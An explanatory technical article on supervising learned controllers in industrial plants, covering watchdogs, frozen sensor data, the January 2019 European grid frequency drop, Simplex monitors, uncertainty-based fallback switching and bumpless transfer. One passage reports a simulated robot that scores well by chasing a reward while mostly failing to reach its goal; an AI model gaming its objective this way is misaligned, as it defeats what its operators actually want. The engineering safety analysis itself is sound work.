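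Even this kind of heartbeat cannot show that the right model is running. Ali and colleagues warn that a learning controller that restarts with fresh random weights outputs noise while appearing healthy. Their software does not start if the stored model does not match the expected design. This turns a silent failure into a dropout, which an ordinary watchdog can detect.

### Steady process or frozen sensor

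If the level in a tank reads exactly 2.00 m for an hour, the controller may be holding it steady or the sensor may have failed. Good control makes the two harder to tell apart because it also keeps the reading constant.

Some communication equipment saves bandwidth by sending a value only when it changes. When no value arrives, the process may be steady or the link may be broken. Engineers can avoid this ambiguity by making the equipment send the value at regular intervals even if it has not changed.

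Detection also has a theoretical limit. *Formal assessment of some properties of Context-Aware Systems* (2020) examines models whose variables take only a few discrete values. It shows that, in general, a variable stuck at one value may be impossible to detect from a system's inputs and outputs, because a moving variable could have produced the same ones. In the undetectable cases it describes, however, the system's alarm would have stayed off even with a healthy variable, so the frozen value is harmless until conditions change.

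Outside such cases, engineers can look for the small random flicker that most real measurements show in their last digits. A perfectly constant value is suspicious unless the equipment rounds it or filters out small changes. Engineers can also compare the reading with other measurements. In the tank from the previous section, an inflow 0.005 cubic metres a second larger than the outflow should raise the level by 1.5 cm a minute. If the flow meters show that difference for five minutes and the level reading doesn't change, it is 7.5 cm lower than the meters imply, so either the level sensor or a flow meter is wrong. This check needs accurate meters, because errors of 5% in each could produce the same difference when the two flows are equal. If the engineers still can't tell whether the reading is current, an operator can change the pump speed slightly and see whether the level responds.

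Luo and colleagues compared sensors this way in a case of slow sensor drift. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be as warm as the water in the shared pipe it feeds. The sensors measuring these temperatures disagreed, and the gap jumped when someone recalibrated them. The team also found sensors stuck at one value, missing readings and physically impossible readings. Automatic checks caught many faults in live data, but the team found others only by watching the controller's performance closely, or when the plant dropped the controller.

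In one system, the software filled short gaps in the data with earlier readings. This keeps a learned controller running through a brief interruption, but it also hides the start of a longer one. Any limit on how old the data can be should therefore count from the last real measurement, not from the last number the model received.

Stale data can do more harm than a complete loss of the controller. If the tank's controller crashes, the pump holds its speed. But if the level reading freezes at 1.95 m, just below the 2 m target, a controller with an integral term keeps adding up the 5 cm error and slowing the pump, even if the actual level is already too high. Once the pump stops, the tank can reach its upper limit in about 6 minutes, compared with 67 minutes if the pump had held its speed.

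A frozen reading can do more harm to a controller that keeps learning, because it also becomes training data. Ali and colleagues reject missing or out-of-range values and limit how far any one bad reading can shift their temperature forecaster. A reading stuck at a plausible temperature would pass both checks every cycle.

### The time budget

The plant has to do four things before the process reaches its limit:

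detection + decision + switching + response of the fallback < time to limit

Detection lasts until the watchdog timer expires. An automatic decision takes a fraction of a second, while an operator may need several minutes. Switching is the time needed to transfer control, and response is the time the fallback needs to stop the drift.

Suppose the tank's learned controller acts every five minutes and the watchdog trips after three missed messages, so detection takes 15 minutes. Gamble and Gao report the same five-minute interval for their cooling system, as do Luo and colleagues for theirs. If the pump holds its last speed, the level rises by about 22 cm before the watchdog trips, leaving 52 of the 67 minutes to respond. If the pump stops when the commands stop, the tank reaches its limit after 6 minutes, which is 9 minutes before the watchdog trips.

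Tripping after a single missed message would barely help in the second case, because it leaves 64 seconds for the decision, the switch and the pump's restart. The better solution is to separate the heartbeat from the commands. A controller can decide every five minutes and still send a heartbeat every five seconds, so the plant detects a crash within 15 seconds. To catch a model that hangs, the local controller can set a deadline inside each cycle. Luo and colleagues' controller had to decide within one minute of receiving fresh measurements, so a local timer could treat a command as late after one minute instead of five.

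### False alarms and late detection

A watchdog with a short limit also trips when nothing is wrong except a few lost messages. If the network loses each message with probability p, independently of the others, a run of n losses begins with probability (1 − p) · pⁿ at any given message. With 1% of messages lost, a healthy controller would cause false alarms at these intervals:

| Missed messages before the alarm | Sent every 5 minutes | Sent every 5 seconds |
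|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min delay, false alarm every 8 hours | 5 s delay, false alarm every 8 minutes |
| 2 | 10 min delay, every 35 days | 10 s delay, every 14 hours |
| 3 | 15 min delay, every 10 years | 15 s delay, every 58 days |
| 4 | 20 min delay, every 960 years | 20 s delay, every 16 years |

Requiring one more missed message before the alarm makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, but at five-minute intervals it also delays the alarm by five minutes. Sending messages more often avoids much of this trade-off. Waiting for four missed heartbeats at five-second intervals gives fewer false alarms than waiting for three missed five-minute messages, and the alarm comes in 20 seconds instead of 15 minutes. Real networks have more false alarms than the table shows because losses tend to come in bursts. A single 30-second interruption would trip every watchdog in the right-hand column.

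How many false alarms a plant can accept depends on its fallback. At a Google data centre, an unnecessary switch to the old rules would waste some energy. At Yokkaichi, a false alarm would send operators back to adjusting two valves by hand, and after a few of these they might well ask for a longer time limit.

The trade-off is harder for frozen values, since sending data more often does not help. An alarm that trips when a reading has not moved for a minute suits the power flow on a busy line, which changes constantly, but it would keep going off on a well-controlled tank, where readings normally hold steady.

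### The European grid in January 2019

The clearest example of a controller acting on stale data involves a conventional automated controller that followed a fixed formula and had no learned components.

The power grid of continental Europe links 26 countries and runs at 50 Hz. The frequency drops when consumers draw more power than generators supply. Each grid operator has a load-frequency controller, which orders power stations to raise or lower their output so that the area exports as much as it has scheduled. It calculates

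area control error = (measured export − scheduled export) + K · (frequency − 50 Hz)

where K is the area's share, in megawatts per hertz, of the grid's response to a change in frequency. A positive error means a surplus, so the controller cuts generation.

At 13:25 on 9 January 2019, a communication line failed between a substation in Austria and one in Germany. It carried measurements from four power lines between the grids of TenneT Germany and APG, its Austrian neighbour. *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations*, the investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that the equipment sent a value only when the value changed. TenneT's controller therefore kept the last total it had received, an export of 723 MW.

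Germany was producing 34 GW of wind power at that moment. Over the rest of that day and the next, wind production fell to as little as 4 GW, and the actual flow reversed to an import of up to 330 MW. The controller still used an export value of 723 MW, so it calculated a surplus that did not exist and cut generation. This left the area up to 1,000 MW short while its control error looked normal. Frequency across the continent was about 30 millihertz (mHz) low on average and at times up to 60 mHz low.

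TenneT's controller took two values for each line, but the equipment had copied both from a single measurement, so TenneT did not have the backup it believed it had.

Amprion, the German operator that monitored the northern half of the grid, noticed the low frequency at about 10:00 on 10 January, more than 20 hours after the freeze. Amprion and its Swiss counterpart Swissgrid then compared the control errors of all the areas. The total was positive, which should have meant a power surplus, but the low frequency indicated a shortage. They concluded that at least one operator was feeding its controller wrong data, but could not tell which.

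TenneT checked its controller's inputs at 17:00 and found no fault, because the backup values were copies of the main ones and so matched them. At 23:00 its staff phoned the neighbouring operators and compared the flow on every line. The figures matched again, because TenneT's staff were reading values from other, working measuring points instead of the ones that fed the controller. A fault in a learned controller's inputs could go unnoticed in the same way if the operators' screen and the model got their data by different routes.

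Between those two checks, the frequency had dropped sharply, reaching 49.808 Hz at 21:02, the largest deviation since 2006. A market-driven swing had added to the long deviation. ENTSO-E explains that such swings happen around the change of the hour, when power stations step to new schedules while demand changes gradually.

The French grid operator's automatic system cut the supply to industrial customers whose contracts allowed it, 1,250 MW within five seconds and 1,700 MW after 30. The frequency stayed more than 100 mHz below normal for 5 minutes and 9 seconds. No one lost power without having agreed to it, but the grid had used almost all of its fast reserve and could not have absorbed another large failure without cutting off more customers.

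The next morning, TenneT compared the controller's actual inputs with its separate calculation of the flows, found the fault, and corrected it at 09:37.

### The dispute over the cause

The grid operators at first played down the measurement fault. On 16 January, ENTSO-E wrote in *frequency drop in continental europe* (2019) that the fault "cannot explain the frequency drop". A day later, Swissgrid wrote more cautiously in *Causes of frequency drop of 10 January still under investigation* (2019) that it could not explain the "entire" drop. The full investigation named both the fault and market-driven swings as causes, but three of its five recommendations dealt with the swings or the reserves to cover them.

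Eurelectric (2019), the association of the European electricity industry, objected that the frozen measurements were the actual cause and the market swings had only made things worse. It feared that the wrong remedy would burden market participants. ENTSO-E replied that the two problems had overlapped, according to its minutes of the meeting where the two sides discussed this, *17th Market European Stakeholder Committee (MESC)* (2019).

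The figures support ENTSO-E's account of the size of the drop. The investigation attributes about 60 mHz of the 192 mHz deviation at 21:02 to the long deviation, which leaves about 132 mHz for the market swing. Neither alone would have brought the frequency near 49.8 Hz. Market swings had reached 168 mHz in February 2018 without this fault. The 60 mHz estimate may be too high, because the investigation's own conversion factor of 27,000 MW per hertz gives only 37 mHz for a 1,000 MW error, although that factor varies with conditions.

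Eurelectric has the better case on what needed fixing in the control system. Market swings were a familiar daily event, but that evening the reserves were weaker than usual because they had been compensating for a false measurement since the previous day. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since grid operators ran the faulty equipment and Eurelectric's members would have paid for tighter market rules. Some market reform did follow. ENTSO-E's *35rd SO ESC Minutes* mention the launch of 15-minute trading periods on 1 October 2025, one of the remedies the investigation had listed.

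### New checks on the grid

ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) describes the checks that grid operators developed after the 2019 fault. The right-hand column below is an inference from the account of that fault.

| Check | Effect on the January 2019 fault |
|---|---|
| Alarm if a line's measurement has not changed enough for, say, one minute | Would probably have caught it within minutes |
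| Separate sources and communication paths for the main and backup values, with an alarm if they differ | Would have caught it, but comparing the two copies would not |
| Comparison with the flow that the operator's grid model estimates | Would have caught it, since TenneT's estimates were correct |
| Comparison of average values with meter readings | Would have failed, because the meter reading came through the same faulty path |
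| Quality codes on each measurement | Would have caught it only if the equipment marked the old value as bad |
| Alarm if grid time drifts by more than 6 seconds in 4 hours | Would have caught it, but hours later |

The last check uses clock drift and needs no measurement from the power lines. Clocks that count the grid's cycles run slow when the frequency is low, and a drift of 6 seconds in 4 hours corresponds to an average deviation of about 20 mHz. Under the old rules, operators took extra measures only when the total drift reached 60 seconds. It was still just short of that at 15:46 on 10 January, 26 hours after the freeze.

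The new alarm would have detected the fault sooner, but not immediately. Grid time lost 29 seconds between the freeze and 10:00 the next morning, an average of 5.6 seconds per four hours, which is slightly below the threshold. The rate of loss was lower at first and rose as the wind dropped, so the alarm would probably have gone off during the night. A lower threshold would have caught the fault earlier, but ordinary fluctuations would also have set off the alarm more often. The alarm also can't locate the fault. If the two coordinators can't find the source in their own data, they still have to ask every operator to check its controller's inputs.

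## Bad commands from a controller that is still connected

Watchdogs and timestamps don't catch harmful commands that arrive on time and are based on recent measurements. The plant has to limit the commands or take control from the learned controller while there is still time to recover.

### Causes of bad commands

Some bad commands start with a bad measurement, such as frozen data. A drifting or miscalibrated sensor can be harder to spot because its reading keeps changing. An attacker can also falsify measurements. Zhang (2026) warns in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, a study of local power grids, that falsified data can get past a grid's usual anomaly checks.

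In other cases the measurements are right, but the controller's training didn't cover the current conditions. Zhang's examples include a heatwave that drives up demand for air conditioning, new charging habits among electric car owners, and irregular cloud shadows over solar panels. A neural network still returns a command in such conditions, with no sign that it is a guess.

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) report in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* that Sage, a learned controller that decides how fast a computer sends data over a network, does well on standard tests but slowed down sharply on a fast link that occasionally lost data. Its throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a conventional method, in the same conditions.

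Equipment also changes after the controller is trained. Pumps wear, cables corrode and transformers age, so the same command no longer has the same effect. Zhang points out that such shifts are small and add up slowly, which makes them hard to tell from random noise.

Finally, a controller may send bad commands while doing exactly what its training rewarded, if the objective left something out. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) includes a simulated robot that is supposed to finish at a goal. The robot earns 50 points for catching a moving treasure and loses points for its distance from the goal. A conventional controller took over more often in some tests than in others. In two of these tests, the average scores were almost the same, 34.3 and 34.0, but the robot finished at the goal in 98% of trials in the first and 6% in the second.

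### Range and rate limits

The simplest defence is to limit the commands. A range limit keeps each command between a minimum and a maximum, and a rate limit restricts how much the value can change from one command to the next. The local controller can apply both with a few lines of logic, whatever program produced the command. Google's two-layer verification also checks each action against lists of constraints.

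These limits work well against extreme or erratic commands, such as a request for three times the pump's capacity or a series that switches between full speed and stop every cycle. They are much less effective against commands that each look reasonable but together cause a problem.

The tank from the earlier sections has a cross-section of 20 square metres, and its level must stay between 1 m and 3 m. Suppose the pump's range limit is 0 to 0.10 cubic metres a second, and its rate limit is a change of 0.02 per five-minute cycle. Water flows in at 0.05, and the learned controller lowers the pump from 0.05 to 0.04. The level then rises by 3 cm a minute and goes from 2 m to 3 m in 33 minutes. By then the controller has sent seven commands, all for 0.04. Both limits allow them because 0.04 is within the range and the only change, the initial drop of 0.01, is within the rate limit.

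Engineers could narrow the range to between 0.045 and 0.055, but then the pump could not keep up with an inflow of 0.06. The rate limit can even delay a correct response, because once the level is close to 3 m, the right command is 0.10, and the pump needs three cycles to get there from 0.04.

These limits apply to the command and take no account of the level. Checking that the level is within bounds would not be enough either. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, so it is in an allowed state, but no command can stop it in time. A useful check has to determine where the plant is heading and whether anything could still keep it within bounds.

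### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for such a check is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of the first and the features of the second. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers and update control software on running systems. The paper applies it to controllers based on deep learning.

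*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a fast program for sorting lists is too complicated to prove correct, but a slow one has been proved correct. To get results that are always correct and usually fast, a computer can run the fast program, check that its output is in order, and use the slow one if the check fails or the fast one takes too long.

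A control command is harder to check, since nobody may know what the right command is. Sha's answer is to check its consequences. The system has a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, set out a version of the monitor's rule, which works like this:

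1. The monitor reads the plant's state and the command that the high-performance controller has proposed.
2. It calculates every state that the plant could reach under that command before the next check.
3. It tests whether any of those states crosses a limit.
4. It tests whether the trusted controller could still take over at the end of the interval and keep the plant within its limits from then on.
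5. If the command passes both tests, the monitor lets it through. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over.

The fourth step separates Simplex from an ordinary limit check. A learned controller could waste energy all day without triggering a switch, because the monitor does not check whether a command is a good one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, and the monitor determines whether they reach the plant.

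Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, and its second controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older control laws can handle. Sha also says engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the monitor, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the design allows for. If a learned controller and its fallback share one overloaded computer, the fallback might not run on time.

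### Why switching at the limit is too late

Yang and colleagues call a state recoverable if the trusted controller can take over in that state and keep the plant safe indefinitely. These states form the recoverable set, which is smaller than the set of allowed states because the trusted controller needs some margin to stop the plant from leaving the allowed states.

Their water tank shows this with a single variable. The level must stay below 11 (the units don't matter). A running pump raises it by 1 per unit of time, and another 1 flows in while the pump shuts down. If the trusted controller takes over at 10.5, the level is still within the limit, but it reaches 11.5 by the time the pump has shut down. When the pump is running, the trusted controller therefore has to take over before the level reaches 10.

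The monitor must also allow for the time until its next check. If it checks every 0.5 units of time, the level can rise by another 0.5 in between. The latest point at which it can switch is therefore

switching level = limit − rise before the next check − rise while the fallback takes effect

which is 11 − 0.5 − 1 = 9.5. Yang and colleagues' own calculation is more cautious. It gives a recoverable set that ends at 9 with the pump running and at about 10.97 with the pump off, so the set depends on what the equipment is doing as well as on the level.

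The same formula shows why the monitor should run faster than the controller it supervises. Suppose the learned controller for the 20-square-metre tank stops the pump while 0.05 cubic metres a second flows in, so that the level rises by 15 cm a minute, and the fallback needs one minute to restart the pump. A monitor that checks every five minutes must allow for a rise of 75 cm before the next check and 15 cm during the restart, so it has to block the stop command above 2.10 m. A monitor that checks every five seconds can allow it up to 2.84 m, and so restricts the learned controller far less.

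In systems with momentum, the boundary also depends on speed. A vehicle that brakes with deceleration a from speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so at twice the speed the monitor must act four times as far from the wall. Tabatabaeipour and Blanke take a similar approach to faults in general in *Calculation of Critical Fault Recovery Time for Nonlinear Systems*. The time to detect, locate and recover from a fault is critical, and they assess it by finding the region from which the control system can still bring the process back.

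### Finding the recoverable set

This set is hard to find for a real process with many variables. Yang and colleagues use a barrier certificate, a function of the plant's state that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or less at the start, and unable to rise above zero while the trusted controller runs. If such a function exists, the plant can never get from the start to an unsafe state under that controller. A Lyapunov function is a related tool that measures how far a system is from rest and shrinks as the system settles. Adhikary and Dey (2026) note that these functions are not easy to find for systems under learned controllers. Simplex avoids much of this difficulty because only the simple controller needs one.

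Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the system simulates the fallback from the current state at every check to see whether it would succeed. Simulation handles complex systems better, but its predictions get less accurate further into the future. A set of safe states that engineers calculate in advance is quicker to use, but it is often much smaller than it could be.

If the safe set is small, the system switches controllers often and unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to enlarge the set for mobile robots by choosing among several trusted controllers to suit the situation. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when a learned controller was running. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth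 of the control period.

All these guarantees depend on a correct model of the plant, correct measurements and a trusted controller that works. Yang and colleagues say that Simplex is not meant to tolerate hardware failures. It is therefore strongest against two of the causes above, unfamiliar conditions and an incomplete objective, as long as the model still holds. A level sensor that reads 50 cm too low gives the same wrong reading to the monitor and the learned controller, and a worn pump shrinks the real recoverable set while the calculated one stays the same. Simplex also can't be used where there is no trusted controller, as with the two valves at Yokkaichi.

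Hobbs and colleagues' strongest evidence from real equipment comes from aircraft with human pilots. US Air Force F-16s have a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in this case was a person, but the same principle applies to an AI, because the monitor responds to the state of the aircraft, whatever the cause of the bad commands.

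### Rapid switching

A monitor that returns control to the learned controller as soon as the plant is recoverable again can start a cycle known as chatter. The learned controller repeatedly pushes the plant to the boundary and the trusted one pulls it back, which wears out the actuators. Each switch can also jolt the process.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means taking control away at one level and giving it back at another. Suppose the tank's learned controller keeps stopping the pump, and the fallback takes over at 2.84 m, restarts the pump within a minute and then runs it at 0.10. If the learned controller gets control back at 2.84 m, the pump restarts about every 2 minutes. If it has to wait until the level falls to 2.40 m, the cycle continues, but the pump restarts only about every 8 minutes.

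A latch keeps the fallback in charge until a separate condition holds, such as a fixed delay or an operator's approval. If the controller sent bad commands despite receiving good data, a delay is not enough, because it does not fix the cause.

Engineers can also blend the two commands near the boundary, or use a filter that changes an unsafe command to the nearest safe one instead of replacing the controller. Hobbs and colleagues write that such filters eliminate chatter, but require more computation, if engineers build them from smooth functions. Jäger and colleagues, however, list chatter among the filters' drawbacks. Engineers who plan to use one would be wise to test it for chatter on their own process.

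### Switching on model uncertainty

If nobody can calculate a recoverable set, a plant can switch away from a learned controller that appears unable to handle current conditions. Zhang tried this on a simulated distribution network, the part of a power grid that delivers electricity to customers. The learned controller adjusted generators, batteries, voltage equipment and a transformer.

Alongside the controller, Zhang trained several critics, neural networks that predict the future score of an action as a range of outcomes with probabilities. This makes it possible to separate two kinds of uncertainty. If every critic predicts a cost of either 80 or 120 with equal chances, they agree, and the uncertainty comes from things like the weather. If some predict 50 and others 150, they disagree, probably because their training never covered the situation. Zhang measures this disagreement as

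U = (1/B) · Σ W(Pb, P*)²

where B is the number of predictions, Pb is one of them, P* is their average and W is the distance between two probability distributions. When U reaches a threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over and calculates the cheapest settings that respect the network's limits for that time step.

To set the threshold, Zhang collected states in which the learned controller had done much worse than a reference policy, and picked a value that would have caught 90% of them. The main test network had 907 connection points, and each action had 286 values. The fallback came on in 75.8% of the held-out test runs and removed 94.0% of the excess penalty for breaking network limits in the critical states. With a threshold that caught 80% of the bad states, it came on in 61.5% of runs and removed 88.0% of that penalty.

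These are large improvements, but much of the gain came from using the learned controller less, since a conventional optimiser stepped in on three runs out of four. The threshold is guaranteed to catch a chosen share of bad states only in the calibration set, and new bad states may look different. Zhang proves that the uncertainty estimate settles down as the number of predictions grows, but not that voltages stay within limits. The fallback depends on its own model of the network, and false measurements would presumably cause errors there too. Zhang ran all the tests in simulation.

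### Detecting unfamiliar states

Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, look at the measurements instead of the critics. They simulated a section of a particle accelerator in which a learned controller sets the strengths of 22 magnets that focus the beam. The fallback is extremum seeking, a method that makes small changes to the settings, measures whether the beam improves, and adjusts them in the direction that improves it. It needs no model and can adapt as the machine changes, but with 22 settings it is slow and may get stuck at a mediocre result.

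Each beam profile consists of 16,000 numbers. Saxena and Scheinker trained a neural network on 680,000 simulated profiles to compress each one into three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, and to reconstruct the profile from them. The training pushes ordinary profiles into a cloud around zero, so the squared distance

d² = z1² + z2² + z3²

shows how unusual a profile is. Above a threshold, control goes to extremum seeking.

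To imitate changed equipment, the researchers gradually moved one magnet by up to 1 m along the beamline, a change the learned controller had never experienced. The beam became ragged, and the detector's score, roughly 2 to 4 for familiar profiles, rose to about 5 to 6. The beam measurements alone were enough to reveal the change, since the detector had no information about the magnet's position.

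The gap between the two groups is narrow, however. If the plotted scores are squared distances, as in the switching rule, and ordinary profiles follow an ideal three-dimensional bell curve, about one in six of them would also score above 5. Saxena and Scheinker did not settle on a threshold and left a full test of the complete switching controller to later work. Their simulation is evidence that the detector responds to a moved magnet, but it is not a guarantee, nor is it yet evidence that switching would save the beam.

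### A wrapper that still reaches the goal

Malaniya and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee. With their method, CALF-Wrapper, a system will eventually reach a target region and stay there if its fallback controller would do so. The method uses a critic to choose between the learned controller and the fallback at each step.

The wrapper first stores the critic's value for the initial state. If the value at a later step exceeds the stored one by at least a margin ν (nu), the learned controller acts and the new value replaces the old one. Otherwise the fallback acts, although the wrapper occasionally lets the learned controller act anyway, with a probability that shrinks towards zero.

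The critic's value has an upper bound, so it can beat the stored value by the required margin, ν, only a limited number of times. If it starts at −10 and can't exceed 0, and ν is 0.5, that is at most 20 times. The random exceptions also run out, because their probabilities add up to a finite number. The fallback then has control for good, and the theorem assumes that it can reach the goal from any state the learned controller might leave the system in.

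Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper in four simulated tasks, with 100 trials for each result. In one, the controller had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The results below are for a poorly trained and a well-trained controller. Each setting relies more on learning than the one above it. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Setting | Goal reached, poorly trained | Goal reached, well trained | Average score, well trained |
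|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback only | 100% | 100% | −373 |
| Conservative | 100% | 100% | −215 |
| Guarded | 100% | 100% | −203 |
| Balanced | 72% | 100% | −220 |
| Almost Open | 2% | 84% | −306 |
| Learned controller only | 0% | 77% | −341 |

The Guarded setting did better than either controller alone, even though the fallback supplied about 85% of the actions. The basic theorem guarantees that the system eventually reaches the goal but sets no deadline, so the low figures for Almost Open, from trials that ended after 200 steps, do not contradict it. A second theorem gives probabilities of reaching the goal by a certain time, under stricter assumptions about the fallback and the critic.

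The wrapper also does nothing to prevent the plant from crossing a limit on the way to its goal, as Malaniya and colleagues acknowledge. In another task, an underwater vehicle had to avoid a contaminated zone. With a poorly trained controller and the Conservative setting, the vehicle reached its goal every time but scored −1,148 on average, compared with −660 for the fallback alone.

The guarantee is also a drawback for a plant that runs all year, because the wrapper eventually leaves the fallback in control permanently and, by default, always uses it inside the target region. At a cooling plant, that region would be normal operation. The method seems better suited to start-ups and large setpoint changes, where the process has to move to a new state. Nobody has yet reported trying it on a physical plant.

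### When the detector fails too

The detectors in the first two methods are also neural networks with limited training data, so they could fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the controller. Critics trained on the same data can produce the same wrong answer. A network that compresses 16,000 numbers into three may represent an unusual beam as close to a normal one. Tests on known anomalies only partly address this risk, because researchers chose the anomalies.

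In Zhang's results, the best version of the detector raised a false alarm on 5.8% of normal days when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. A network with those rates would have a false alarm about every 17 normal days and still miss one unfamiliar day in 20. False alarms also reduce trust. Hobbs and colleagues report that, during the F-16 system's development, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

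A detector can also be good at spotting unfamiliar days but poor at predicting harm. Simpler detectors, which measure only how far the data lie from the training data, spotted unfamiliar days almost as well as Zhang's but did not help predict how much performance the learned controller would lose. The rank correlation between their scores and the loss was between −0.22 and −0.16, compared with 0.61 for disagreement among the critics. For limit violations, the correlations were 0.04 to 0.11, compared with 0.46 for disagreement. Disagreement is clearly the better signal, but with a correlation of 0.46 it would still rank some harmful days below harmless ones.

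Simplex gives defenders of switching a good reply, because its monitor doesn't have to recognise unfamiliar conditions. It only needs information about the plant's current state and what the fallback can do from there. This moves the risk to the plant model and the sensors, which engineers understand better than a neural network. CALF-Wrapper reduces the reliance on accuracy in another way, since its basic guarantee only requires a critic that is bounded above. A poor critic worsens performance, but the fallback still gets control eventually.

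Engineers can also search for a controller's failures before they happen in the plant. Hè and colleagues trained a search program to find conditions in which a learned controller does badly and some conventional method does well. It found cases where three controllers for computer networks lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance. The researchers then turned these cases into simple rules that correct the controller's action in risky states, and the first round of rules closed 79% to 85% of the gap. The rules also helped in difficult cases generated by other search methods. Retraining one controller, Sage, on hard cases had worked less well because it made normal performance worse. The search needs a realistic simulator and covers only the conditions that engineers define as possible, so it could miss failures that occur under other conditions.

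The monitor also needs checks. The F-16 system does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation signal might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. When that system switches itself off, a pilot is still flying the aircraft. In a plant, losing the monitor would leave the learned controller unsupervised, so learned control should also end if the monitor fails.

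## Handing over to the automatic fallback

Once a watchdog or monitor ends learned control, the fallback has to take over the plant in whatever state it is in. A fallback that works well in normal service can still fail at the handover. Its first command may be far off, or the learned controller may have left the plant in a state the fallback can't handle. The fallback may also have stopped working months earlier without anyone noticing. Most of the evidence comes from conventional automation, but one pair of trials in real buildings involved a learned controller.

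### Integral action and windup

The automatic fallback in a process plant will usually be a PID loop. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID.

The integral term causes most of the problems at a handover, because it depends on past errors. A proportional term alone always leaves some error. In one of Åström and Murray's examples, raising the proportional gain from 1 to 5 cuts this error from 50% to 17% of the change in setpoint. The integral term removes the remaining error, and once the process has settled, it alone holds the valve at the opening the process needs.

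Integral action only works if the controller's output reaches the actuator. Åström and Murray simulate a car whose cruise control meets a slope so steep that the car slows down even at full throttle. The integral term keeps growing although the throttle can't open any further, a build-up engineers call windup. The car is back at its target speed 20 seconds after the slope begins, but the accumulated integral keeps the throttle fully open, so the car overshoots and needs another 15 seconds to settle.

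A fallback on standby can wind up in the same way. *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer*, a university course page, explains that windup also occurs when something other than the controller, such as an operator, moves the actuator. A learned controller moving the valve has the same effect on a PID loop running in the background.

Take the steam-heated tank with its time constant of 20 minutes, and suppose that each extra 1% of valve opening raises its resting temperature by 1 °C. The fallback has a setpoint of 60 °C, a proportional gain of 2% per degree and an integral gain of 0.5% per degree per minute. The learned controller saves steam by holding the tank at 59 °C, with the valve at 40%. In the background, the fallback calculates an error of 1 °C that never goes away, so its integral term grows by 0.5% every minute. If that term starts at 38%, it reaches 68% after an hour, and the fallback's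 output is

2 · 1 + 68 = 70%

If the learned controller drops out now, the valve jumps from 40% to 70%. The tank heats to almost 65 °C within about eight minutes before the integral term unwinds enough to bring the temperature back down. After two hours on standby, the fallback's first command would open the valve fully. Neither the fallback's tuning nor the learned controller's last command was at fault.

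### Bumpless transfer

The remedy is bumpless transfer, which makes the incoming controller start from the current output. The simplest version sets the integral term at the moment of the switch:

integral term = current valve position − proportional term

In the example, that is 40 − 2 = 38%. The fallback's first command is then 40%, the same as the learned controller's last command. The integral term gradually raises the command, and the tank settles at 60 °C with an overshoot of only about 0.2 °C.

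Åström and Murray describe a version that runs continuously, so the fallback is ready at any time. While another controller or a person moves the valve, the fallback's integral term I changes according to

dI/dt = Ki · e + Kt · (actual valve position − fallback's own output)

where e is the error and Kt the tracking gain. The second part pulls the fallback's output towards the actual valve position. The two parts balance when the outputs differ by Ki · e / Kt. With a tracking gain of 5 per minute, the tank's fallback would be off by 0.5 · 1 / 5, or 0.1% of valve opening, instead of 30%. A much higher gain would bring the two even closer together, but Åström and Murray warn that measurement noise could then reset the integral term at the wrong moment.

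Bumpless transfer is a standard function of industrial controllers. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes it for the company's PID function, along with a setting that turns it off for loops without integral action. Bumpless transfer needs the actual output as an input, so engineers who add a learned controller to an existing loop have to feed that controller's commands, or preferably the measured valve position, back to the PID loop.

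A small coding error can bring the bump back. In the course page's example, a heater runs at a fixed 25% for 100 seconds, then switches to a proportional-integral (PI) controller. The controller starts from the heater's actual output, which should prevent a jump. But its proportional term responds to the change in error since the last calculation, and the stored error is still zero because the controller has not run before. With the course's gain of 10% per degree, a heater 5 °C below its setpoint would get an extra 50 percentage points of power in the first step. The corrected version skips the first calculation and leaves the setpoint out of the proportional term.

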